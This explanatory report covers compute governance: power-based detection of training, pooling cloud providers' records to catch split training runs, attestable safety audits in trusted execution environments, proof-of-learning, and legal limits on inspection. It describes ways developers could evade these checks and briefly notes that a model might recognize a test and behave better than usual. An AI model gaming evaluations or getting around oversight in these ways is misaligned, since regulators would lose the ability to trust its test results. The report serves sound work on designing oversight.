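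More detailed measurements expose more private information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical measurements revealed a neural network's architecture and weights, so a regulator would have to guard rapidly sampled current measurements. A facility meter reveals much less because it measures the combined draw of thousands of chips, but for the same reason it can't identify which tenant is training. The regulator would need the provider's allocation records for that, and those records may be false when the operator is the one being checked.

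Fast probes also generate a lot of data, about 1.7 terabytes a day for one probe taking 10 million two-byte readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy was still 95% at a sampling rate 256 times lower, which would reduce the data to less than 7 gigabytes a day. A small computer beside the probe could also classify the signal and keep only the result, provided the regulator controlled that computer too.

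A regulator might not need a probe on every chip, since all the accelerators in a large training run go through the same steps together. If a hidden run occupied 20% of a cluster, probes on 14 randomly chosen accelerators would have a 96% chance of covering at least one used in the run. For a run on 1% of the cluster, the regulator would need about 300 probes for a similar chance. These figures assume that the operator can't predict which accelerators the regulator will choose and that a probe always recognizes training. They also assume that the regulator knows about all the accelerators, because a probe can't detect work in an undeclared building.

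## Compute spread across providers or owned by the developer

Even accurate measurements at one cloud provider leave out whatever the customer runs elsewhere. A company may hold several accounts with one provider, rent from several providers, or combine rented chips with its own. Honest developers do this routinely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the method notes for a research institute's database, lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers in 2026. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

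Subletting makes it harder to tell who is using how much compute. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft gets some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. The smaller companies may not know who those customers are.

### The comparison with banking

In compute structuring, a developer divides a training run among providers so that no single provider sees enough of it to report. In banking, structuring means making several smaller cash deposits to avoid the report that US banks must file for cash transactions above $10,000. Banks respond by adding up a customer's deposits and reporting suspicious patterns below the limit.

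Compute structuring should be easier to detect than the structuring of cash deposits in some ways. Few companies can supply enough accelerators for a frontier training run, while thousands of bank branches accept cash. The parts of a run also have to exchange data or pass on a partly trained model, which can leave traces that separate cash deposits don't. But two providers may estimate the same amount of compute differently, whereas a dollar is worth the same at every bank.

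### Adding up what several providers see

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, worked out how providers could find split training runs by pooling their records. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
- Providers can record the hardware, duration, network use and power of each workload without reading the customer's code or data.
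- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers report large workloads to each other or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training a frontier model within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist's last assumption is that detection only has to make a secret training run take three years or more, because frontier models will have advanced by then.

The fourth assumption is the furthest from current practice. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that US cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or share customer information with the government. The November export rule has since pushed overseas data centers to check who owns their customers, but it doesn't require providers to pool usage records.

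The proposed method has four steps:

1. Each provider compares a workload with thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between nodes. If the workload exceeds all three, or the customer declares it as training, the provider labels it "training". If it exceeds only one or two, the label is "potentially training". The provider ignores the rest.
2. Software gathers a customer's labeled workloads from all providers and adds up those that ran one after another.
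3. It also adds up workloads that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combines both kinds.
4. If any combined total or rate exceeds the limit, the software marks the customer for inspection.

For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a first threshold of about 10²⁴, because many smaller workloads could add up to a large one. That is equivalent to about 325 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization. They would set the rate limit so low that a frontier model would take three to four years to train. For 10²⁶ operations in three years:

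10²⁶ ÷ 94.6 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

About 2,700 H100s can reach that rate. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, enough for nearly 5,000 clusters of that size. A few companies own most of the chips, so far fewer customers than that would exceed the limit, though probably still more than the handful of frontier developers that Seferis and Fist have in mind.

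### How well the method should work

Seferis and Fist assessed their method by reasoning through cases. They ran no experiments or simulations.

They are most convincing for workloads run one after another, because each provider can flag the customer's rate without information from the others. Finishing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days requires a rate about twelve times the limit above.

For workloads that run in parallel, Seferis and Fist rely on the updates that copies of a model send between clusters. They expect this traffic to remain large and follow a regular pattern even if a developer reduced it a thousandfold. They identify one failure case, in which the parts of a model can train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. Researchers had tried this only at scales far below the frontier.

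Seferis and Fist's third case is a disguised workload. They argue that a disguise can add activity but can't reduce the compute that training needs, so the workload would still exceed the thresholds. The argument is strong when the provider calculates the total from its own billing records. But the thresholds don't separate training from inference. A large chatbot service on a fast network could exceed all three, and the provider would label it "training". Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect few customers at this scale and consider a missed training run much worse than an unnecessary inspection.

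### Why classification still matters

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defense against structuring fails if customers can hide training from the provider hosting it. This is true if providers exclude every workload that their classifier labels as inference. If providers include all large workloads, they don't need an accurate classifier to find candidates, but they have to investigate many legitimate inference services.

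Suppose a developer divides a run equally among three providers, and only the three parts together cross the threshold. If each provider recognizes its part 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will find all three parts 86% of the time (0.95³). At 70% each, they will find all three only 34% of the time. In practice, the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a disguise that worked at one provider might work at all three.

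At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06%, an honest company running inference at three providers would have about a 9% chance of at least one false flag, assuming independent errors. Using the classifier to decide which customers to investigate first would be safer than using it to remove workloads from the total.

### What providers would have to share

The method requires four kinds of information from each provider.

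| Information | Purpose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and owners | Recognizing the same customer at several providers | Shell companies look like separate customers |
| Start and end times | Finding workloads that overlap or follow one another | Providers need a common format |
| Total compute and rate | Adding up the parts | Providers may estimate utilization differently |
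| Traffic between sites | Finding clusters that work together | Honest customers also move large amounts of data |

Customer identification is the weakest point, because the software adds up only the workloads recorded under one customer's identifier, and an owner can hide behind shell companies registered as separate customers.

Traffic records could help if the software also compared clusters belonging to different customers. Heim and colleagues note that the volume and timing of data leaving a cluster can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in a training run. Billing requires only the volume, so providers would also have to keep the destination addresses. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) think that monitoring volumes and addresses might reveal parallel structuring, but that detecting it will be difficult if providers don't share information.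 They also expect that developers could mask their communication patterns.

#### A central reporting body

In the simplest arrangement, every provider sends its records to one agency, which adds them up. Seferis and Fist suggest that the records use customer identifiers instead of legal names. The agency could still ask a provider to reveal the name behind a suspicious total, trace the owners, and request more data. It could also correct for subletting. If a small cloud company reported 5,000 accelerators rented to Microsoft, and Microsoft reported the same 5,000 rented to a developer, the agency would need to count them only once.

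Such an agency would hold a list of every large AI project at the participating providers, which would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. It would also have trouble following a customer across borders. Heim and colleagues propose an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering but leaves national agencies to collect transaction reports and exchange information about particular cases. A similar body for compute would therefore still need governments to cooperate. Heim and colleagues warn that countries skeptical of AI risks may offer looser rules to attract investment.

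#### Matching records privately

Heim and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving information sharing between providers, though they don't specify a method. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Exchanging hashes of the names wouldn't be enough, because a competitor could easily guess names, hash them and check for matches.

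The providers could then add up a shared customer's compute without revealing their individual figures. Each provider splits its figure into random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each provider then announces the sum of the numbers it holds. These sums add up to the customer's total, but no one learns what another provider contributed. This requires at least three providers, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

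Private matching works best for honest customers, who give every provider the same company registration number. It can't detect that companies with different numbers share a hidden owner, though an agency's investigators might. Providers could use private matching for routine checks and reveal their records to a regulator only when a customer's total compute across providers crosses a limit. They would still have to agree on how to identify companies and measure compute.

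### Training over slow or distant links

Seferis and Fist based their view of parallel training partly on experiments with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on four servers with eight GPUs each. These experiments reduced communication about 500-fold. Later results cover larger models and longer distances.

Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" training for runs that one organization coordinates across several sites, and "decentralized" training for runs that volunteers or other contributors carry out without a central coordinator. Developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, although the distances between the sites aren't public. Start-ups have trained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. As of mid-2025, those models performed worse than others of similar size, possibly because the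 start-ups focused on showing that the approach worked.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which separate clusters train at their own pace and a central synchronizer combines their results. The paper reports performance comparable to standard training across several model sizes, including models that use only some of their parameters for each token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, one experiment trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, using 236 times less bandwidth than synchronized training.

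This weakens the argument that training over slow links won't scale, but 12 billion parameters is still far from Llama 3's 405 billion. The new methods also don't eliminate traffic. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model over the internet, the copies of the model synchronized every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 GB, so sending a full copy every 38 minutes would come to about 30 TB a day. Compression could reduce this, but a provider could probably still notice the traffic. It would have difficulty telling what the traffic was for, since a video service or a company backing up its data might transfer as much.

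Honest developers now have good reasons to train across sites. Kryś and colleagues expect power shortages at single locations to encourage this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lists training on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure at the same time as a benefit, because the run can continue during an outage. Seferis and Fist treat a training workload as suspicious if it exchanges data with the outside. If multi-site training becomes common, that rule will produce more false alarms, and providers will need customers to declare which sites are working together.

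*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern inference, makes the stronger claim that low-communication methods can make each node's compute and bandwidth indistinguishable from non-AI work, but it does not test this. The methods reduce traffic between clusters, but training within each cluster still involves the backward pass and weight updates that classifiers look for. Splitting training across smaller clusters is a more plausible way to avoid detection, since a provider that examines only very large rentals could overlook each one. Pooled records would matter more in that case.

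Decentralized training on privately owned GPUs could bypass cloud providers. Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest cloud companies to keep leading at the frontier, because low-communication training doesn't reduce the total compute required, and these companies can use the same methods on far more chips.

### Developers that operate their own data centers

Pooling records among cloud providers doesn't help much if the developer owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. It gives the amounts in H100 equivalents, based on 8-bit speed.

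| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

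The medians add up to about 6.1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rented virtually all their capacity, account for 2.9 million of this, or 48%. So about half of these developers' combined compute was rented from other companies. The share would be 30% if every estimate were off in the direction that lowers it, and 64% if every estimate were off in the direction that raises it. The figures exclude Chinese developers and cover all compute use, so the share for training alone could be different.

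A cloud provider can be a separate company from the developer and still have a financial stake in it. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main providers in 2025, have both invested in Anthropic. Leaving out Anthropic's compute reduces the share to about 28%, and some of that came from Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, so independent providers supplied less than 28% of the compute.

Cloud providers and AI developers can be closely linked. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. Amazon could easily identify the tenant but would have a lot to lose by reporting it. Heim and colleagues warn that closely linked companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid AI development.

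The share of compute that AI developers rent could rise or fall. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning more of their compute, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. SpaceX has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, although its AI division competes with both. A provider that competes with its customer has less reason to cover up the customer's violations and more reason to study the customer's usage data.

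Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover compute that a company supplies to itself, so that a developer can't avoid them by labeling its training as internal use. Google's data-center division, for example, would have to keep records on Google DeepMind as it would on an outside customer. The division might have better data, because a company that runs the whole system can read chip counters and job schedules directly. But a regulator would have to rely on one part of a company to report on another.

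### Checking the provider

A chip register would require sellers and owners to report each sale or transfer of advanced chips, and a regulator could compare it with usage records. The 2023 executive order took a step in this direction by requiring companies to report the location and total capacity of very large clusters. Ownership is concentrated enough to make a register practical. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

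A register wouldn't show who was using the chips. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and cloud customers, which is one reason Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's compute ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

Auditors can check the allocation records against other documents. If a provider leaves a rental of 10,000 accelerators for 90 days out of its usage log, its accounts should still contain about $43 million in revenue, assuming $2 per accelerator-hour. The site would also have used about 30 gigawatt-hours of electricity, at 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator. To hide the rental, the provider would have to make consistent false entries in several systems. Audits are less effective for a company's own training because there may be no outside customer, contract or payment to compare with the records. The auditor would have to rely on internal budgets and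 job schedules, which the company can change more easily.

In a spot inspection, an inspector can choose racks at random and check the chips' serial numbers against the register. If the register were wrong for 5% of a building's racks, checking 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Finding out what the chips are running would require protected telemetry or the regulator's own sensors. Inspections cover only the sites the regulator knows about. They also cover only the day of the visit, so the provider shouldn't receive much notice.

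Employees may know about false records or undeclared sites that inspectors would miss. Heim and colleagues recommend a whistleblower scheme, especially for providers with close ties to developers. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a secret network with tens of thousands of nodes would need visits from technicians, adding potential witnesses. Its approach also relies on countries locating and tracking a very large share of existing chips from the start, so that few remain for a hidden network.

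Heim and colleagues suggest licensing large providers, as governments license operators of other critical infrastructure. A license could require audits and a degree of independence between the cloud business and the AI business. The government would need inspectors who understand both businesses, which Heim and colleagues expect would require additional staff.

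## Proving facts about code, data and models without revealing them

A regulator may know how much compute a developer used without knowing what data the model was trained on. If a developer trains the same model twice on the same chips, using two different collections of ten trillion tokens, both runs perform the same number of operations. The bill and the power readings will look almost identical, even if only one collection contains material that the law prohibits.

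A safety test leaves even less of a trace. A single GPU generating 200 tokens a second can answer 500 test prompts, at 1,000 tokens each, in about 42 minutes. On a cluster that serves users around the clock, this looks like ordinary inference, and the power data don't show the prompts or the model's answers.

Heim and colleagues considered routine access to customers' code and data unacceptable, and suggested confidential computing as a possible way to check facts about them without that access. The customer's program would run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the operator could not access, and would release only the facts the customer had agreed to disclose.

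### How remote attestation works

Someone far away can check which program is running inside a TEE through a procedure called remote attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. Nobody, including the chip's owner, is supposed to be able to extract it.
2. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes hashes of the firmware and software it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
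3. The software creates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes one and keeps the other inside the TEE.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the public key and a fresh random number from the verifier.
5. The verifier checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the measurements match software it trusts.
6. If they do, the verifier encrypts its data with the public key. Only the software inside the TEE can decrypt them.
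7. The software does its work, and the chip signs the agreed result.

The report identifies the software but doesn't show that it does what its developers claim, so someone has to inspect the code first. If the developers publish the code and build instructions, anyone can rebuild the program and check that its measurement matches the one in the report.

### A test with a secret model and secret questions

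*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for testing a model when the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the questions. The auditor keeps the questions secret because a developer who knew them could train the model to answer them.

A regulator might allow a chatbot on the market only if it gives toxic answers to no more than 3% of 500 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts, some of which try to get around a model's safeguards. The regulator and the auditor agree on the test program and the prompts. A cloud server then starts a TEE, and the developer and the auditor each check its signed report. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.

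Inside the TEE, the software decrypts the weights and the test and computes a hash of each. It runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps faulty or malicious code from interfering with the rest of the software. The model gives 12 toxic answers, or 2.4%, the same rate Schnabl and colleagues measured in their prototype. The chip signs a statement containing both hashes and the score, and the software publishes it in a public log. The regulator can verify that the model got this score on this test without seeing the weights.

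The signature doesn't make the score more precise. With only 500 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.1%, so the model might exceed the 3% limit. The signature also can't show whether the model recognized the test and behaved better than usual.

A developer could test ten versions of a model and try to keep the nine worst scores out of the log. The protocol makes this harder to hide because the software publishes its first report before it receives the model, so an abandoned test leaves an entry without a score. But that entry doesn't identify the model, and a network failure would leave the same kind of entry.

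Most importantly, the developer could pass the test with one model and serve users another. Schnabl and colleagues address this by separately running the chatbot in a TEE too. The software there compares the hash of the loaded weights with the one in the log and doesn't start if they differ. Each answer then comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model. This works only for users whose questions go to such a server. The developer could run a different model on an ordinary server next to it, and the log wouldn't show it. Filters, hidden instructions and tools outside the weights can also change how a chatbot behaves, so the signed statement would have to cover them.

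### What the demonstrations cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The enclave had no GPU and limited memory, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. The model generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a GPU.

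The reported cost is 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure appears to leave out the enclave. The prices per 100,000 tokens are $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $5.80 in the enclave, so inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on the GPU. Most of the increase comes from not using a GPU, because the enclave only slightly more than doubled the cost. A test that generated 500,000 tokens would still cost just $29, although it would take about three days.

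Compression makes the result harder to interpret. The protocol can produce a signed record showing that the compressed model came from the full one, but the two may behave differently. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%, though they also differed in how much text they could take in.

Accelerators with their own TEEs remove much of the need to compress models. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how fast one server with eight NVIDIA B200s and an Intel processor ran with its protections on and off. They report repeated measurements for models of up to 229 billion parameters. With well-configured software, inference was about 1% to 3% slower. With standard software, the slowdown could reach 30% to 40%.

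The difference comes mostly from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command, and one step of text generation can require about 185 commands, so the delay can add up to more than 2 milliseconds per step. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs also slows that traffic by 10% to 18%, and better software can't remove that slowdown.

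Training depends heavily on traffic between GPUs, so it slows down more. Models with 41 billion and about 43 billion parameters trained 11% to 13% more slowly, and a run using 8-bit numbers took 24% longer. A 13% slowdown would add a week to a 54-day run like Llama 3's.

That estimate may be too low for a frontier run, which uses thousands of servers. In ordinary clusters, a network card can transfer data directly to and from GPU memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to pass through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the resulting delay. A new hardware standard, TDISP, could restore direct transfers, but their system didn't support it yet.

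Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low overheads. They assumed the hardware was secure and didn't measure how long attestation takes. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) is somewhat less favorable. On a single H100, it found a clear delay for users and a steady loss of throughput, and recommended measuring each model separately instead of assuming a fixed overhead.

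Everyone who relies on these reports has to trust the hardware vendor. In the Nitro prototype, the vendor is Amazon, which also runs the cloud service. That is acceptable if Amazon is checking a tenant, but it gives a regulator little protection against Amazon itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on TEEs from several vendors, so that each party can choose which vendor to trust, but a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose the model and the questions.

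### Replaying the training run

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proof-of-learning, a method by Jia and colleagues in which a verifier checks a training run by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between saves. The verifier later picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the weights saved at the end. The verifier can't require an exact match, because chips may round numbers slightly differently each time.

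One copy of the weights of a model the size of Llama 3 takes up about 810 GB. Saving a copy every hour for 54 days would require about a petabyte of storage, which costs around $21,000 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Resuming training exactly also requires the optimizer's internal values, which can take up several times as much space as the weights.

Repeating the training is the larger expense. If the developer had falsified 5% of the hourly intervals, a verifier would have to repeat about 60 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. On 16,384 GPUs at $2 an hour each, this would cost about $2 million, or nearly 5% of the cost of the original run.

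The verifier would also see the weights and the training data. Under Shavit's proposal, chips would save hashes of the weights during training. Inspectors would compare these with the developer's records, and the replay would take place on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted. Setting up such a cluster is both a political and a technical problem, and provably secure and efficient protocols for the checks don't exist yet. Even a perfect replay would cover only the run the developer declared, so ruling out a secret run would require an account of all the developer's compute.

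### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation on secret data produced a stated result, without revealing the data. For example, a developer could prove that a model with a given hash produced certain answers. The verifier checks the proof mathematically and doesn't have to trust a chipmaker or repeat the calculation.

The disadvantage of these proofs is that they are slow. Schnabl and colleagues call proofs of AI inference "orders of magnitude slower" than their own method but give no measured slowdown. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the calculation, the 42-minute safety test would take about a month on the same hardware, and a 54-day training run would take 148 years. Shavit also rejected zero-knowledge proofs for training because they were too inefficient at that scale. They might become practical for small models or short tests sooner than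 for training.

### Attacks by someone who has the machine

Researchers have broken the protections of commercial TEEs several times, sometimes with physical access to the hardware. The consequences could be worse for a regulator than for an ordinary customer, because an attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could produce genuine-looking signed reports of tests that never took place.

Vendors can fix some flaws with new firmware, and a verifier can then reject machines that still run the old version because the signed report includes a measurement of the firmware. Chipmakers exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats they design for. This is reasonable for protecting a bank's data in a guarded building, but much less reassuring when the building's owner is the party under suspicion. Schnabl and colleagues include physical attackers in their threat model and rely on memory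 encryption to stop them, so their protocol assumes more protection than chipmakers promise.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect. A company trying to avoid a reporting duty would probably look for software flaws, which existing safeguards can make hard to exploit. A state with a specialized laboratory could take a chip apart, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Against such a state, the paper recommends combining inspections with hardware that shows evidence of tampering. According to the paper, the more serious threat from states is a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacturing, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

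### What exists and what is still a design

The taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The table shows its ratings for the mechanisms that could verify a developer's claims and compares them with the evidence above.

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Established practice in other fields, but labor-intensive |
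| Attestation with commercial TEEs | Near-term | Products on sale to protect customers' data |
| Attested facts about AI workloads | Requires research and development | Safety-test prototype by Schnabl and colleagues; speed tests on eight GPUs by Asad and Grunseid |
| Proof of training | Requires research and development | Early protocols |
| Separate guarantee processor | Requires research and development | Designs |

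The third rating partly reflects a hardware limitation that no longer applies. The taxonomy reported that NVIDIA's confidential computing didn't support several GPUs at once, but two months later Asad and Grunseid published measurements from eight. This makes it realistic to test a large model on one server, but not yet to attest a frontier training run.

The guarantee processor is the most ambitious design in the table. It would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitor everything going in and out. It could record how many operations the chip performed and which data it used, and it would erase its secrets if someone opened the enclosure. Its designers are confident that some version would work but expect early ones to compromise on security. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

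### How the same technology blinds the provider

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing as a way for customers to protect their code and data from the cloud provider itself. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes how customers can also keep their own encryption keys. If a developer uses both, the provider has no technical means of reading the developer's code or data.

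The provider may also lose detailed performance data. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables the tools that record individual operations on the GPU, because the timing of those operations could reveal secrets. Asad and Grunseid could still measure power and overall utilization, but a provider would need the customer's cooperation to take any readings inside the protected machine.

The provider can still measure workloads from outside the TEE, but it might have to recalibrate its classifiers. In one test with standard software, confidential mode cut a GPU's power draw from 687 to 543 watts because the chip spent more time waiting. A customer could also agree to run an attested monitoring program inside the TEE that reports only its conclusions to the provider.

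### Could a government order the provider to look inside?

Lu argues that forcing US providers to inspect encrypted data could violate two parts of the Constitution. One is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally apply when a company searches data for its own purposes, but it can if the company acts as the government's agent.

In cases about child sexual abuse material, courts have had to decide when a platform that searches users' files is acting as a government agent. Federal law requires online platforms to report such material if they find it, but not to look for it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google had not acted as a government agent when it scanned a user's files. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have been safe for the same reason, because it required providers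 to report only the training runs they knew about. A law that made them search customers' training data would be much harder to defend.

Fourth Amendment protection also depends on the type of data. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the amendment didn't protect the phone numbers a person dialed, because the caller had voluntarily given them to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat chip purchases and usage logs similarly. She believes encrypted training data deserve more protection, and compares encrypting a file to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers encryption closer to writing in a code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

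If a provider's classifier flagged a training run, investigators might need a warrant before examining the data behind it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an appeals court ruled against investigators who had opened files without a warrant after Google's software flagged them, because no Google employee had viewed them first. Other appeals courts have been more lenient toward investigators.

Consent is probably the best answer to the Fourth Amendment objection. A provider could state in its contracts that it will inspect certain workloads and share the results with the government. Courts disagree about whether accepting terms of service counts as consent, partly because most people never read them. That concern is weaker for a developer whose lawyers negotiate a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But the three largest providers' current terms contain no such clause. If the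 law required every provider to add one, a developer could argue that it had no real choice.

Lu's other objection concerns the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually allow laws that require companies to disclose uncontroversial facts, such as how many chips a customer used. They may be stricter about a law that requires a provider to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, since that is partly a matter of opinion.

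Lu argues that requiring a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech, because the code would contradict the company's public promises about privacy. Apple had a similar dispute with the FBI in 2016, after a judge ordered it to help unlock a gunman's phone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never resolved the issue.

The strongest reply is that courts distinguish between expressive and purely functional code, and a decryption tool is purely functional. Lu relies mainly on two appeals court decisions on encryption, but both involved academics who wanted to share source code, and one was later withdrawn. It's uncertain whether judges would extend the same protection to a tool that a provider used only internally. Lu answers that encryption is both functional and expressive for companies that have made privacy part of their public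 identity. Even if a court rejected that argument, a law giving the government access to every customer's data would still be open to the Fourth Amendment objection.

Lu recommends limiting mandatory reports to objective usage data and using privacy-preserving technology for anything more detailed. With attestation, a developer could prove its model's safety score without the provider having to decrypt anything. A compulsory backdoor into the trusted execution environment (TEE) would give developers less reason to trust the TEE with their weights. If the backdoor also let someone change the TEE's contents, a signed test result would no longer be reliable evidence.

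## Restricting or stopping a customer's compute

A provider controls the machines, so it can act on a violation it finds, or on a lawful order about one, without seeing the customer's code. In 2024 Heim and colleagues therefore rated account-level enforcement, which withdraws service from a customer, as highly feasible. They thought model-level enforcement, which stops one particular model, was impossible unless the provider could see the customer's code or data.

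### From refusing an order to closing an account

Closing an account is the most severe option. Heim and colleagues also mention slowing a customer's access, reducing its resources and turning off a single workload. The table lists six actions from mildest to most severe, with rough estimates of how quickly each takes effect.

| Action | What the provider must know | How quickly it works | Can the provider reverse it? |
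|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new capacity | Who the customer is and how much it already rents | Before any work starts, but with no effect on machines already rented | Yes, by accepting the next order |
| Require proof of a permit | Which permit the work needs and whether the document is genuine | Before the work starts, or at a set deadline | Yes, once the customer has the permit |
| Cap the customer's quota | The customer's total use across all its accounts | At once for new machines | Yes, by raising the cap |
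| Pause a job | Which machines the job is using | Seconds to minutes | Yes, from the last saved copy, if the machines are still free |
| Isolate the job's network | Which connections to block | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but users lose service in the meantime |
| Suspend the account | Which account to suspend | Minutes | Account access within minutes, but services may take hours |

Refusing an order does the least damage, since the customer has no work to lose. For a large training run, a provider can withhold the machines until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. Staff would need to check a permit with the agency that issued it, because a customer could forge one. A permit can also become necessary during a rental, as with the 90-day deadline that Jones Day describes in the US remote-access rule.

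A quota limits how fast a customer can train a model. If a provider capped a customer at 2,700 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about three years at 40% utilization. The cap wouldn't work if the customer could open a second account through a shell company.

A provider can also slow a running job. On some servers, it can use the management controller to limit the accelerators' power. The accelerators in a training run wait for each other at every step, so limiting a few of them could slow the whole run.

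Pausing a job is easy on a managed platform, where the provider's own software starts and stops jobs. On bare metal, the provider has to either ask the tenant to pause the job or switch off the machines, which erases the accelerators' memory. A hypervisor can freeze a virtual machine, but the other machines in the job would probably treat it as failed and stop with an error.

The effect of isolating a customer's network depends on which connections the provider blocks. Blocking the internet connection cuts off a chatbot's users and stops anyone from copying the weights out, but a training run can continue if its data are stored nearby. Blocking the links between nodes stops training at the next synchronization. The provider controls both sets of connections, even on bare-metal servers.

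### What Microsoft could establish without reading files

In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls intercepted through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit such use. Nine days after the report, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm.

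On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain subscriptions held by Israel's Ministry of Defense, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft never accessed the ministry's content. The reviewers read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

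Business records can show which services a customer bought, how much it used and in which country, but not whether the stored files were phone calls or whose calls they were. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian* had sources outside Microsoft with information the company couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. The allegation about content therefore depended mainly on those sources, while Microsoft's records supported the surrounding facts. That was enough for Microsoft to enforce its own terms, but a regulator seeking a fine would probably need stronger evidence.

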